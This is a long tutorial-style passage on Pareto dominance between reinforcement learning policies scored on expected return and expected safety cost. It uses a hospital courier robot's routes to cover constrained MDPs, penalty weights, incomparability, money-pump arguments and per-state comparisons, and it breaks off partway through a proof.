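# Pareto Dominance Between Policies Scored on Return and Safety Cost

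## Scoring a policy by its return and its safety cost

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers usually rank policies by the total reward each earns on average. When a system can also hurt people or break things, they may add a second number that totals the harm, and the policy that is best on one number may not be best on the other. Pareto dominance is a cautious way to rank policies on both numbers. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

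### A courier robot as a decision process

Suppose, for example, that a hospital's courier robot carries a parcel from the mailroom to a ward and back five times a shift, and can choose among several routes. The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook.

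An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The courier robot's state is the stretch of corridor it is in, whether it is carrying a parcel, how many runs remain, and whether it has just bumped into somebody. Its actions are picking a route at the mailroom door and driving on in a corridor. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. If the courier drives on through a crowded stretch of the lobby, it reaches the far end without a bump with probability 0.6 and after a bump with probability 0.4. It gets a numerical reward after each action, gaining 3 points for every parcel it delivers and losing 0.2 for every stretch it drives, to account for time and battery.

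"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that still affects what happens next. If the robot's bumper softened with every knock, the designer would have to add the number of knocks to the state.

A policy, usually written π, determines what the robot does in every state. At the mailroom door, it might assign probability 1 to the lobby, or 0.5 each to the lobby and a service corridor.

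The return is the total reward from start to finish. In tasks with no natural end, this total could grow without limit, so researchers discount each reward by multiplying it by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its value. The courier's shift ends after the fifth run, so its return is the plain sum of the rewards, which is the same as setting γ to 1.

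### Two expected sums

Chance enters through the transitions, and through the policy as well if it randomises. Totals therefore differ from shift to shift, and what describes the policy is their average. Write r_t for the reward at step t and c_t for a separate harm signal at the same step. The two scores are

J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

J_c(π) = E[ c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that can happen when the robot starts its shift and follows π. J_r is the expected return, and higher is better. J_c is the expected safety cost, and lower is better.

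*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among things they should not touch. Its default cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other step. If these costs are summed without discounting, J_c is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, notes that a cost can also be a physical quantity. The courier's cost is simple, like Safety Gym's default, and is 1 for each stretch on which it bumps into somebody.

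Papers use different sign conventions for return and safety cost. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) treats every objective as a reward to maximise, so a harm has to enter with a minus sign and the pair (10, 4) becomes (10, −4). The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) also uses only rewards, and sets lower bounds on them where other writers set upper bounds on costs. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead negates the reward, so that lower is better on both scores. These choices don't change which policy is better on each score, but anyone copying a pair of numbers from one paper to another should check whether higher or lower is better.

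Differences in scale cause more trouble than differences in sign. Theoretical work in this field mostly uses discounted sums, while many benchmark tasks set their cost limits on the plain sum over an episode. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, warn that a limit has to be on the same scale as J_c. Suppose a robot has a 10 percent chance of a contact on each of 1,000 steps. The expected plain sum is 100 contacts, and with γ = 0.99 the expected discounted sum is about 10. With a limit of 25, the robot would pass if costs were discounted but exceed the limit by a factor of four if they were not. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is among the papers that give the cost its own discount factor, which lets a designer count late harms nearly in full while discounting late rewards heavily.

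### Why the harm signal stays out of the reward

The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for every bump and keep a single score. Sutton and Barto suggest this for a robot that collects empty cans, which would get negative reward when it bumps into things. The suggestion rests on what they call the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If that is right, a separate cost signal seems unnecessary.

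Ray and colleagues argued on practical grounds for keeping return and safety cost separate. A designer knows roughly how much safety she wants. If the two are combined into one number, she has to choose a penalty weight instead, and she can't work out before training which weight will produce that level of safety. She therefore picks a weight, trains the robot, looks at what it does, and tries again.

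Ray and colleagues note that too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, while with too severe a one the agent may fail to learn anything. Suppose the hospital deducts 0.1 points from the courier robot's score per bump. A run through the lobby crosses two crowded stretches, each with a 0.4 chance of a bump, so the expected penalty is 0.08 points. An extra stretch of corridor loses the robot 0.2 points, so it would not take even one to avoid the lobby. Now suppose the penalty is 50 points. Early in training the robot has not yet found the ward, so every excursion brings bumps and no deliveries. It may well learn to stay in the mailroom, where it scores zero.

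Their own experiments include the limiting case of no penalty. On the 18 Safety Gym tasks with hazards, they trained PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the task reward alone, and then trained a version with a penalty that adjusts during training to hold J_c to a limit. Averaged over the tasks, the version with the penalty had about 2.6 percent of the excess cost of the version without it, and about 24 percent of the return. The results show how far a policy can stray from safe behaviour when its reward leaves out harm, but we can infer little about hospitals from the size of the gap, because the designers built these tasks so that reward and safety would conflict.

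Later work bears out the difficulty of choosing a weight. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took eight simulated tasks and trained policies with 25 fixed weights, spread between 0.1 and 10. The best weight depended heavily on the task. So did the price of safety. In a task where a robot drives to a series of goals, the best fixed weight for a cost limit of 25 gave a return of 23.8, and the best one for a limit of 10 gave 5.8. In a task where it drives in circles, the same tightening took the return only from 45.2 to 43.4. A weight that someone has tuned on one task is a poor guide to the next. (Even after the sweep some of the chosen weights overshot: in a button-pressing task the average cost came to 11.4 against the limit of 10, though with a spread between training runs of about 2.)

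Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does not limit the harm done during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. This matters a great deal when a robot learns among real patients, but hardly affects a comparison between finished policies. They also conjecture, without testing it, that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

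Merging return and safety cost into one score also hides how much each contributed, which may be the most serious loss when comparing policies. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has driven into a vase and whose owner asks why it didn't swerve. With a single score, the robot can answer only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. If it had kept its objectives separate, it could answer that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percent. The owner could then dispute either that estimate or the weight the robot gave to the dog. Similarly, if each bump takes half a point off the courier's score, a merged score of 8 could come from 10 points with four bumps or from 8 points with none.

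One objection to a separate cost is the reward hypothesis, which holds that a single reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to state the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, so whether one reward suffices depends on the goals. Even if one does, the designer still has to find it, and the difficulty of finding it was the original complaint. The other objection is harder to answer. People can misspecify a cost as easily as a reward, so some critics say the constrained approach only moves the problem. Ray and colleagues report this criticism and reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That seems fair, but J_c can still be no more accurate than the signal it is computed from. If the courier's sensors miss every foot it rolls over, its J_c will be falsely low.

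### Putting a limit on the cost

Researchers usually treat a separate cost as a limit. A constrained MDP adds a cost signal and a human-set safety budget d to an MDP. Policies whose J_c is no more than d are called feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest J_r. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) writes this as maximising J_r subject to J_c ≤ d. The standard source is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which was concerned with more than safety. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Some researchers prefer to set no limit and to treat safety as one more objective alongside the reward. Both approaches start from J_r and J_c, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the field between them.

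### Four policies for the courier

Each of the courier's four policies follows a fixed route. Every run starts and ends at the mailroom and delivers one parcel, and bumps do not slow the robot.

| Policy | Route | Stretches per run | Risky stretches, with the chance of a bump on each | J_r | J_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | through the main lobby | 5 | 2, at 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| B | along the service corridor | 5 | 2, at 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
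| C | past the canteen | 7 | 3, at 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| D | around the building, by a fenced lane | 8 | none | 7 | 0 |

Under policy A, a run earns 3 points for the parcel and loses 0.2 on each of five stretches, which leaves 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2 points. A shift has five runs, so J_r = 5 × 2 = 10. Each of the two lobby stretches has a 0.4 chance of a bump, and a bump has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 per run and 5 × 0.8 = 4 per shift. This total holds even if bumps cluster, for example because visiting hours fill the whole lobby, since averages add up whether or not the events are independent. So A = (10, 4).

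The reward calculation for B is the same because its loop has the same number of stretches. Only the chance of a bump differs, so the safety cost is 5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1 and B = (10, 1). C and D have longer loops and so earn fewer points. The same method gives C = (8, 3) and D = (7, 0).

Some choices among these four policies depend on how much return a hospital would give up to avoid a bump. D never touches anyone but earns 3 points less per shift than B, and a hospital could reasonably choose either. A safety budget of 2 would rule out A and C and leave B with the highest return. A budget of 4 would allow all four, with A and B tied for the highest return.

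Choosing between A and B involves no such trade-off. Both deliver the same parcels over the same distance and earn 10 points, but under A the robot bumps into people three more times per shift on average. Does that make B the better policy?

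## How one policy dominates another

Pareto dominance ranks policy B above policy A. It ranks two policies only when their scores do not conflict, so neither dominates when one has a higher return and the other has a lower safety cost.

### The definitions

Let π and π′ be any two policies. Then π is at least as good as π′ on both scores if

J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π′) and J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π′).

The second inequality is reversed because a lower safety cost is better. π dominates π′ if both inequalities hold and at least one is strict, meaning that π has a higher return or a lower safety cost. It strictly dominates π′ if both are strict. Two policies are incomparable if each is better than the other on one score.

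The courier's four policies make six pairs.

| Pair | J_r | J_c | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 and 10 | 4 and 1 | B dominates A, but not strictly |
| B and C | 10 and 8 | 1 and 3 | B strictly dominates C |
| A and C | 10 and 8 | 4 and 3 | incomparable |
| A and D | 10 and 7 | 4 and 0 | incomparable |
| B and D | 10 and 7 | 1 and 0 | incomparable |
| C and D | 8 and 7 | 3 and 0 | incomparable |

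Policy B has a higher return and a lower safety cost than policy C, so it strictly dominates C. B ties A on return and has a lower safety cost, so it dominates A, but not strictly. In each of the other four pairs, the policy with the higher return also has the higher safety cost because it bumps into more people, so neither policy dominates the other.

Dominance ignores how large the differences between policies are. A route that earned 1,000 points with 3.01 bumps per shift would still be incomparable with C, which earns 8 points with 3 bumps, although almost everyone would readily choose the first. Dominance does not specify how many points a bump is worth, so it cannot rank two routes when their ranking depends on that value.

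### Four quarters around a policy

On a graph, each policy is a point, with return increasing to the right and safety cost increasing upwards. A vertical and a horizontal line through B divide the graph into four quadrants.

Any policy in the lower right quarter would earn more than B and do less harm, so it would strictly dominate B. None of the other three policies is there. B strictly dominates every policy in the upper left quarter, including C. Policies in the remaining two quarters are incomparable with B, because those in the upper right earn more but do more harm, and those in the lower left, such as D, do less harm but earn less.

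A lies on the vertical line directly above B, so it is in none of the quarters. Every policy on that line above B earns 10 points and causes more than one bump, so B dominates it. Any policy on the line below B would dominate B. Policies on the horizontal line tie with B on safety cost. Those to the right of B dominate it, and B dominates those to the left.

Policies on the vertical line have exactly equal returns, so a tiny change can break the tie. If a new floor in the lobby saved a little battery and raised A's return to 10.01, A would move into the upper right quarter and become incomparable with B. A would still bump into people three more times per shift than B, for a return only 0.01 higher. Anyone who applies dominance to measured scores therefore needs a tolerance for small differences.

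### The properties of the ordering

Dominance is irreflexive, which means that no policy dominates itself. To do so it would have to beat itself on one of the scores.

It is also transitive. Suppose that π dominates π′ and that π′ dominates π″. Then

J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π′) ≥ J_r(π″) and J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π″),

so π is at least as good as π″ on both scores. Because π dominates π′, one of these two chains begins with a strict inequality, and a chain with one strict link is strict from end to end. So π is better than π″ on that score, and dominates it.

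These two properties rule out cycles. If each policy in a series dominated the next, and the last dominated the first, then by transitivity the first would dominate itself, which no policy can do. In particular, two policies can never dominate each other.

This kind of relation is a strict partial order. It is partial because it doesn't rank every pair of policies with different scores. For example, neither B nor D dominates the other. Hayes and colleagues point out that nobody can determine the best policy from such an ordering without extra information about how to prioritise the objectives. A hospital could supply that information by setting a safety budget or by deciding how many points a bump is worth.

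Incomparability, unlike dominance, is not transitive. B is incomparable with D, and D with A, but B dominates A. This is a problem when someone chooses between policies two at a time.

### Pareto-optimal and weakly Pareto-optimal

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. If the hospital can choose only from the four routes, B and D are Pareto-optimal, but A and C are not because B dominates both.

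A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no available policy strictly dominates it. This condition is easier to satisfy than Pareto optimality, so B and D still qualify. A now qualifies too, because no policy earns more than 10 points and so none can beat A on both scores. C still fails. A search that stops when it can find no policy with both a higher return and a lower safety cost might stop at A, which has four bumps per shift, even though another policy earns the same return with one.

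Any finite list of policies contains at least one that is Pareto-optimal. A search can find one by starting at any policy on the list and repeatedly moving to a policy that dominates the current one, until none does. The search must end because the list is finite and dominance has no cycles, so it never returns to a policy it has left. By transitivity, the final policy dominates the starting one, unless they are the same.

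An infinite set of policies may contain no Pareto-optimal policy. Suppose a series of policies each have a safety cost of one bump and earn 9, 9.9, 9.99 points and so on, but no policy earns 10. Each one dominates the one before it, so none is Pareto-optimal. There are infinitely many randomised policies, so this problem could arise for them, but it does not in the simplest decision processes. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use the fact that with finitely many states and actions, and discounted rewards, the achievable scores form a convex polytope. For two scores, this is a polygon that includes its edges, so policies can reach the best values rather than only approach them.

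### The same words in different papers

Writers on this subject agree more about the idea of dominance than about its vocabulary, and they use different terms for policies like A.

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) write that one solution "strictly dominates" another if it is worse on no measure and better on at least one. Despite the word "strictly", this is plain dominance as defined above, and by this definition B strictly dominates A. But they explain that certain solutions belong on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal solutions, because no other solution has both a higher reward and fewer failures. By that test A belongs on the frontier, because no policy has a higher return.

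The two readings conflict in García and Fernández's own results. Their algorithm starts from a safe but mediocre controller and looks for improvements by adding random noise to its actions, with the amount set by a parameter σ. In one experiment, a simulated car learns to drive into a garage without hitting a wall or an obstacle. They recorded the total reward and the number of collisions over 500 trials for several values of σ, and averaged them over ten runs. The car had the highest reward, about 3,053, at σ = 0.09, with an average of 78.8 collisions. It had no collisions either without added noise or at σ = 0.0009, and its reward was slightly higher at σ = 0.0009.

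If that slight gain is real, the setting with a little noise dominates the setting with none, because it earns more reward and the two tie on collisions. García and Fernández still put every setting except the noisiest on the frontier, which fits their explanation but contradicts their definition. This does little harm to their conclusions, because they leave the final choice to the researcher and recommend σ = 0.0009, not zero, to anyone who cares most about avoiding collisions. But a reader who took every setting on the frontier to be equally defensible could still pick the one with no noise and lose some reward without reducing collisions.

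Hayes and colleagues define dominance by a formula that requires only one strict gain, so A is not on their frontier. In words, they describe the frontier slightly differently, as the policies for which no other policy has values "equal or better in *all* objectives". Suppose the hospital had a second service corridor, a mirror image of the first, which also scored (10, 1). Under the formula, both corridors are on the frontier, because neither is better than the other on any objective. Read literally, the description excludes both, since each has an equal. Hayes and colleagues clearly intend the formula, as they go on to say that it is enough to keep one of several policies with the same values.

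Two papers from 2026 also require only one strict gain. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, say one set of returns "Pareto-dominates" another. Kubo and colleagues write "(strictly) dominates" for the same relation, so readers have to check the inequalities to see what "strictly" means.

The term "weakly dominates" is more confusing because its meaning varies between fields. In game theory, a strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. B weakly dominates A in the corresponding sense for policies. In multi-objective optimisation, the term often means only "at least as good on every objective", with no gain required. B weakly dominates A in this sense too, but it also weakly dominates its mirror image and even itself.

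### Equal, tied and incomparable

Neither of two policies dominates the other if they have the same scores, like the two mirror-image corridors, or if each is better on one score, like A and D. Thakar and colleagues call the pair "non-dominated" in both cases. Only the first case is a draw, so the term doesn't imply that A and D are equally good.

An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz shows why two options need not be equally good when neither seems better. *Incommensurable Values* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes it as a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career, perhaps with somewhat higher pay, would be better than the musical one. But it does not seem to be, so the original careers were not equally good.

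Ruth Chang, another philosopher, calls this the small improvement argument. The idea had appeared earlier in work on preferences, including a 1958 version by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. The same argument applies to policies. Neither A nor D dominates the other. Moving the robot from the lobby to the service corridor turns A into B. B is better than A because it has the same return and three fewer bumps, but it still does not dominate D, which has no bumps. If A and D had been equal, any improvement to A would have made it better than D, so they were not equal.

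A slight improvement to one of two equal policies makes it dominate the other, but incomparable policies can remain incomparable even after one improves a lot. If one of two mirror-image corridors became a little less crowded, the policy using it would dominate the other. A could lose nearly all of its four bumps and remain incomparable with D. It would dominate D only if it lost all four, which would bring it to (10, 0) and tie it with D on safety cost. The online essay *there are no coherence theorems* uses the same contrast to distinguish indifference from what it calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg.

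When two policies tie on only one score, as A and B do, the policy that is better on the other score dominates. The two policies are therefore neither equal nor incomparable.

A hospital with a fixed exchange rate between points and bumps would get a different result from the same test. If it counts each bump as a loss of 0.75 points, A is worth 10 − 4 × 0.75 = 7, the same as D, so the two are equally good. B, the improved version of A, is worth 9.25 and so ranks ahead of D, as it should if A and D were equal. The test therefore shows that A and D are not equal under dominance, but it does not rule out a sensible hospital regarding them as equal.

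Philosophers disagree about what Raz's example proves. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) gives two standard interpretations, that rational preferences may be incomplete or that they may be indeterminate. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument cannot distinguish real incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than". Chang thinks that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, and she calls such things "on a par". This dispute does not affect dominance, which is a relation between exact numbers, but it does affect how a hospital should interpret an incomparable pair. The hospital's values may really leave A and D unranked, or it may not yet have worked out how bad a bump is.

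### Choosing one step at a time

Suppose the hospital's engineers follow a rule never to replace the current policy with one that it dominates. They can still end up with a policy that an earlier one dominates. The robot starts on B. Someone proposes D, which would end the bumps, and the rule allows the change because B does not dominate D. A year later, someone proposes A, which would earn 3 points more than D. D does not dominate A, so the rule allows that too. The robot now delivers as much as it did under B but bumps into people three more times per shift.

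From A, the rule would then allow a change to a longer fenced route with scores of (6, 0), and from that to a more crowded and slightly slower one with scores of (9, 6). Each change looks like a reasonable trade-off, but both the fast routes and the safe routes keep getting worse.

No fixed penalty per bump could justify both of the first two changes. Going from B to D gives up 3 points to avoid one bump, which makes sense only if avoiding a bump is worth at least 3 points. Going from D to A adds four bumps to gain 3 points, which makes sense only if avoiding a bump is worth at most 0.75 points. The rule doesn't detect this inconsistency because it compares each new policy only with the one in use, and because dominance doesn't specify how many points avoiding a bump is worth.

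Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, because a trader who accepts each offer ends up with something worse than what she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson discusses one with the same structure as the move from B to D to A. The chooser in his version knows the offers in advance, so surprise does not explain the result.

Gustafsson argues that, of the two choices, the mistake must be giving up B, because that could not lead to anything better than B and might lead to A, which is worse. The later step from D to A cannot be the mistake. By then B is unavailable and no longer matters, so the chooser faces two incomparable options and may take either. A cautious chooser who knows that A is coming should therefore keep B.

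This first pump is also a poor way of exploiting anyone, as Gustafsson concedes, because nothing obliges the chooser to take the second trade. She may stop at D, which is no worse than B. He therefore constructs a longer pump that turns the chooser's caution against her. It can be retold with the courier if the hospital has two more routes. One is a busier service corridor, B′, with scores of (10, 2), and the other is a longer fenced lane, D′, with (6, 0). The robot starts on B. The hospital knows that it will get four offers in this order, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

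1. B′ = (10, 2)
2. A = (10, 4)
3. D = (7, 0)
4. D′ = (6, 0)

If the hospital refuses all four offers, it keeps B. A careful hospital works backwards from the last offer, D′. It might accept or refuse D′, because B and D′ are incomparable. It therefore accepts D if offered it, because refusing could leave it with D′, which is worse than D, and could not get it anything better than D. The offer of A is then a choice between A and D, which are also incomparable, so the hospital might choose either. It accepts the first offer, B′, because refusing could leave it with A, which is worse than B′, and could not get it anything better than B′. As a result, the robot has two bumps per shift when it could have had one for the same return.

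Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. If he is right, the hospital should not rely on dominance alone. Dominance could still be right about every pair it ranks, because a complete ranking can agree with it on those pairs and also compare the pairs it leaves incomparable. Any fixed positive penalty per bump produces such a ranking.

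*There are no coherence theorems* rejects the claim that advanced artificial agents must behave as if they maximised the expected value of a single score, or else fall into traps like these. It argues that an agent can avoid the traps by remembering what it has turned down and never choosing an option worse than one it has already rejected. Under this rule, a hospital that has given up B for D refuses A, because B dominates A. In the longer series, the hospital will not accept A after refusing B′, or D′ after refusing D. It can therefore refuse B′ safely, and it ends with B or D.

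The rule would be a bad one if it ever forced a chooser to take the worse of two options, and the essay gives a short proof that it does not. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is better than Z. The rule excludes Y because X is better than Y. By transitivity, X is also better than Z. Both remaining options are therefore worse than X, and she would not have turned X down if she had foreseen this.

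The proof assumes she knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Without that knowledge, the rule can fail. Suppose the hospital gives up B for D, and building work then closes both the fenced lane and the service corridor, leaving only A and C. B dominates both, so the rule excludes both, even though the robot must use one of them.

Gustafsson's point about sunk costs also counts against the rule, since the rule makes the choice between D and A depend on an option that no longer exists. The objection is weaker for a robot's policies than for trades, because a policy is a computer file and the hospital can keep B when it installs D. As long as the corridor stays open, B is still available when someone proposes A, and comparing A with B does not involve sunk costs. The engineers can therefore avoid the trap by comparing each proposal with every policy they could still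 use, not just the current one.

### From the start and from every state

J_r and J_c are averages from the start of a shift. Hayes and colleagues also define a policy's expected return and expected safety cost from each state, in the same way except that the sum begins in that state. These scores allow a stricter comparison, in which one policy must be at least as good as the other on both scores in every state, and better on at least one score in at least one state.

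A policy can dominate another from the start without passing that test. Suppose the robot spends each shift entirely in the east or the west wing, and each shift counts as a single step, so the decision process has two states. Policies P and Q both earn 10 points in either wing. The robot works in the east wing on 90 percent of shifts.

| Policy | J_c in the east wing | J_c in the west wing | J_c from the start |
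|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 |

Measured from the start, P dominates Q, with the same return and 2.6 fewer bumps on average. But in the west wing Q dominates P, and patients there would be safer under Q. The average doesn't show this because the robot rarely works there.

The ranking also depends on where the robot works. If it spends a share w of its shifts in the west wing, the expected safety cost is 1 + 2w under P and 4 − 2w under Q. P dominates Q when w is below 0.75, the two policies have equal scores at exactly 0.75, and Q dominates P above it. If a hospital moved the robot permanently to the west wing, Q would therefore dominate P, even though neither policy had changed. If one policy is at least as good as another in every state, no change in where shifts begin can reverse their ranking.

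The remedy here is to follow P in the east wing and Q in the west. This combined policy has an expected safety cost of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. It is at least as good as P and Q in both wings, and it dominates both from the start, so P is not Pareto-optimal even though it dominates Q.

Scores from the start can also miss an improvement altogether. If the robot never worked in the west wing, P and the combined policy would both score (10, 1), even though P is worse there. Kubo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every state has some chance of being the starting state. An improvement in any state then affects the average, so a policy that is at least as good in every state and better in one also dominates from the start. A policy that dominates from the start can still be worse in some states, as P and Q show, since the robot in their example does sometimes start in the west wing.

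## Why the safer of two equal-return policies should rank higher

Policies A and B both earn 10 points per shift, with an average of four bumps under A and one under B. B therefore dominates A, but the definition of dominance alone doesn't give a hospital a reason to prefer B. The argument that B is better has three premises.

1. Expected return, J_r, and expected safety cost, J_c, contain everything relevant to the comparison.
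2. When return is fixed, a lower expected safety cost is better, at every level of cost.
3. A and B have equal return, and B has the lower safety cost.

The hospital needs to compare only the two scores (premise 1). Only the safety cost differs (premise 3), and a lower safety cost is better (premise 2), so B is better. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

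### What the two scores leave out

Premise 1 can easily fail in practice. Suppose the service corridor passes a ward where patients sleep during the day, and under B the robot wakes five of them per shift. Neither return nor safety cost includes this, so a hospital could reasonably keep the robot in the lobby even though B dominates A.

The hospital can fix the comparison by adding wakings as a third score and requiring a dominant policy to be at least as good on all three. A becomes (10, 4, 0) and B becomes (10, 1, 5), so neither dominates. Adding a score can remove a dominance ranking but can't reverse it, because the dominated policy is still worse on one of the original scores, as A is on bumps.

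Designers may notice that a score is missing only after they see what a policy does. Hayes and colleagues imagine a system that controls traffic in part of a city and treats pollution as a single objective. When a map of the results shows high pollution around a school, the designers split that objective into two scores, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places.

The hospital could split bumps in the same way. Suppose the robot hits only visitors in the lobby and only porters in the service corridor. With a separate score for each group, A is (10, 4, 0) and B is (10, 0, 1), and neither dominates because A is safer for porters and B is safer for visitors. A hospital that uses a single J_c counts every bump the same, whoever it hits. That seems reasonable for visitors and porters, but less so if the people in the service corridor are recovering from surgery.

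Premise 1 also assumes that averages tell the hospital enough about rare disasters and that the robot's sensors register every bump.

### When a policy is already safe enough

Ray and colleagues would reject premise 2 for many costs. They prefer constraints to multi-objective methods because they think safety generally has a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer". If up to five light bumps per shift did no harm, the hospital would gain nothing by switching the robot from policy A to policy B.

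By contrast, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) assumes that more of any objective is better when everything else is equal, and adds that exceptions are hard to think of without "a highly unnatural notion of reward".

Whether a lower safety cost always makes a policy better depends on what the cost measures. If it counts injuries, one fewer is always better. If it measures a warning sign, such as how close a robot comes to people, further reductions may well stop improving safety at some point. A robot that stays four metres away from everyone may be no safer than one that stays three metres away.

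The objection is therefore to the cost function, and the objector can correct it. Let d be the saturation point, which a constrained MDP would use as its safety budget. The corrected cost is the excess over d:

max(0, J_c − d)

With d = 5, neither A nor B has any excess, so both score (10, 0) and neither dominates, which is the result the objector wanted. With d = 2, A has an excess of 2 and B has none, so B dominates A again. Changing d changes the cost but not the dominance rule.

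The correction affects other pairs too. A and D were incomparable under the original cost, but with d = 5 the fenced route D scores (7, 0), so A dominates it even though the robot never touches anyone under D. A hospital that is reluctant to call the fenced route worse than the lobby presumably thinks that four bumps do some harm.

The threshold for harm might also apply to each shift rather than to the average. Suppose the first five bumps in a shift are harmless and every later one hurts somebody. If bumps are independent, the robot has more than five on about 17 percent of shifts under A, but only about one shift in 7,000 under B. Both policies average fewer than five bumps, but A is expected to cause more harmful ones, so B dominates A.

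A scoring function can be flat above a threshold as well as below it. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give an example that has a fixed positive value once an objective reaches a required level, and is zero otherwise. Similarly, if a hospital had to pay a fixed fine for any policy that averaged more than half a bump per shift, it would pay the same under A and B. But the three extra bumps under A would still hurt people, and the fine doesn't reflect that harm.

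Ray and colleagues use the excess over the limit to report how badly an algorithm breaks a constraint, but they compare two agents differently when both satisfy the constraint and have trained for equally long. One agent dominates the other if its return is at least as high and its cost rate is at least as low, and it is better on one of them. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training, divided by the number of steps. They include all of this cost, not just the excess, because they think equal sums of costs typically carry equal risk.

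This does not strictly contradict their view of saturation, which concerns the limit on a policy's J_c, while the cost rate concerns the training that produced the policy. But a bump does as much harm after training as during it, so if costs below the limit matter during training, it is hard to see why they would stop mattering afterwards.

### Rewards that already include the harm

Premise 3 is true of the courier because the two routes are equally long and bumps don't affect the reward. A tie in return means something different if the designer has already subtracted a penalty for harm from the reward.

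Suppose the hospital deducts 0.5 points per bump, so B's return falls to 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5. A shortcut through a waiting room earns 11 points before the deduction and causes three bumps, so its return is 11 − 0.5 × 3 = 9.5. B dominates the shortcut because their returns are equal and B has two fewer bumps. But if 0.5 points reflects the full harm of a bump, the returns already account for those two bumps, and the hospital should be indifferent between the policies. The dominance comparison counts the two bumps twice, once in the return and once in J_c. Without the deduction, the scores are (11, 3) for the shortcut and (10, 1) for B, and the two policies are incomparable.

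This mistake doesn't change which of A and B ranks higher. With the deduction, A's return is 8 and B's is 9.5, so B strictly dominates A.

Designers can avoid double counting by keeping harm out of the reward, as Ray and colleagues did for the unconstrained algorithms in their experiments. They can also leave a deduction in the reward if it covers a different effect of the same event than the safety cost does. If a bump delayed a parcel and hurt somebody, the delay could reduce the reward and the injury could add to the safety cost.

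### Agreement among scoring functions

Another way to defend the ranking is to start from hospitals that do combine return and safety cost, using a scoring function f(J_r, J_c), and work out what they would all agree on. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* calls this the utility-based approach. It derives the right set of policies to consider from what is known about the function, instead of assuming that the Pareto-optimal policies are that set.

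Assume only that f rises whenever J_r rises and J_c stays the same, and falls whenever J_c rises and J_r stays the same. Call such a function strict. One example is J_r − 0.5 J_c, which subtracts the same amount for each bump. Another is J_r − J_c², where each additional bump on average lowers the score by more than the one before. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives a practical reason to use curved functions. In some communication systems, doubling how often the hardware transmits more than doubles its wear, so a fixed penalty per transmission would misstate the wear.

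Every strict function ranks B above A because B has the same return and a lower cost. In general, π dominates π′ if and only if every strict function gives π the higher score.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that π dominates π′. Replace the scores of π′ with those of π one at a time, starting with the return:

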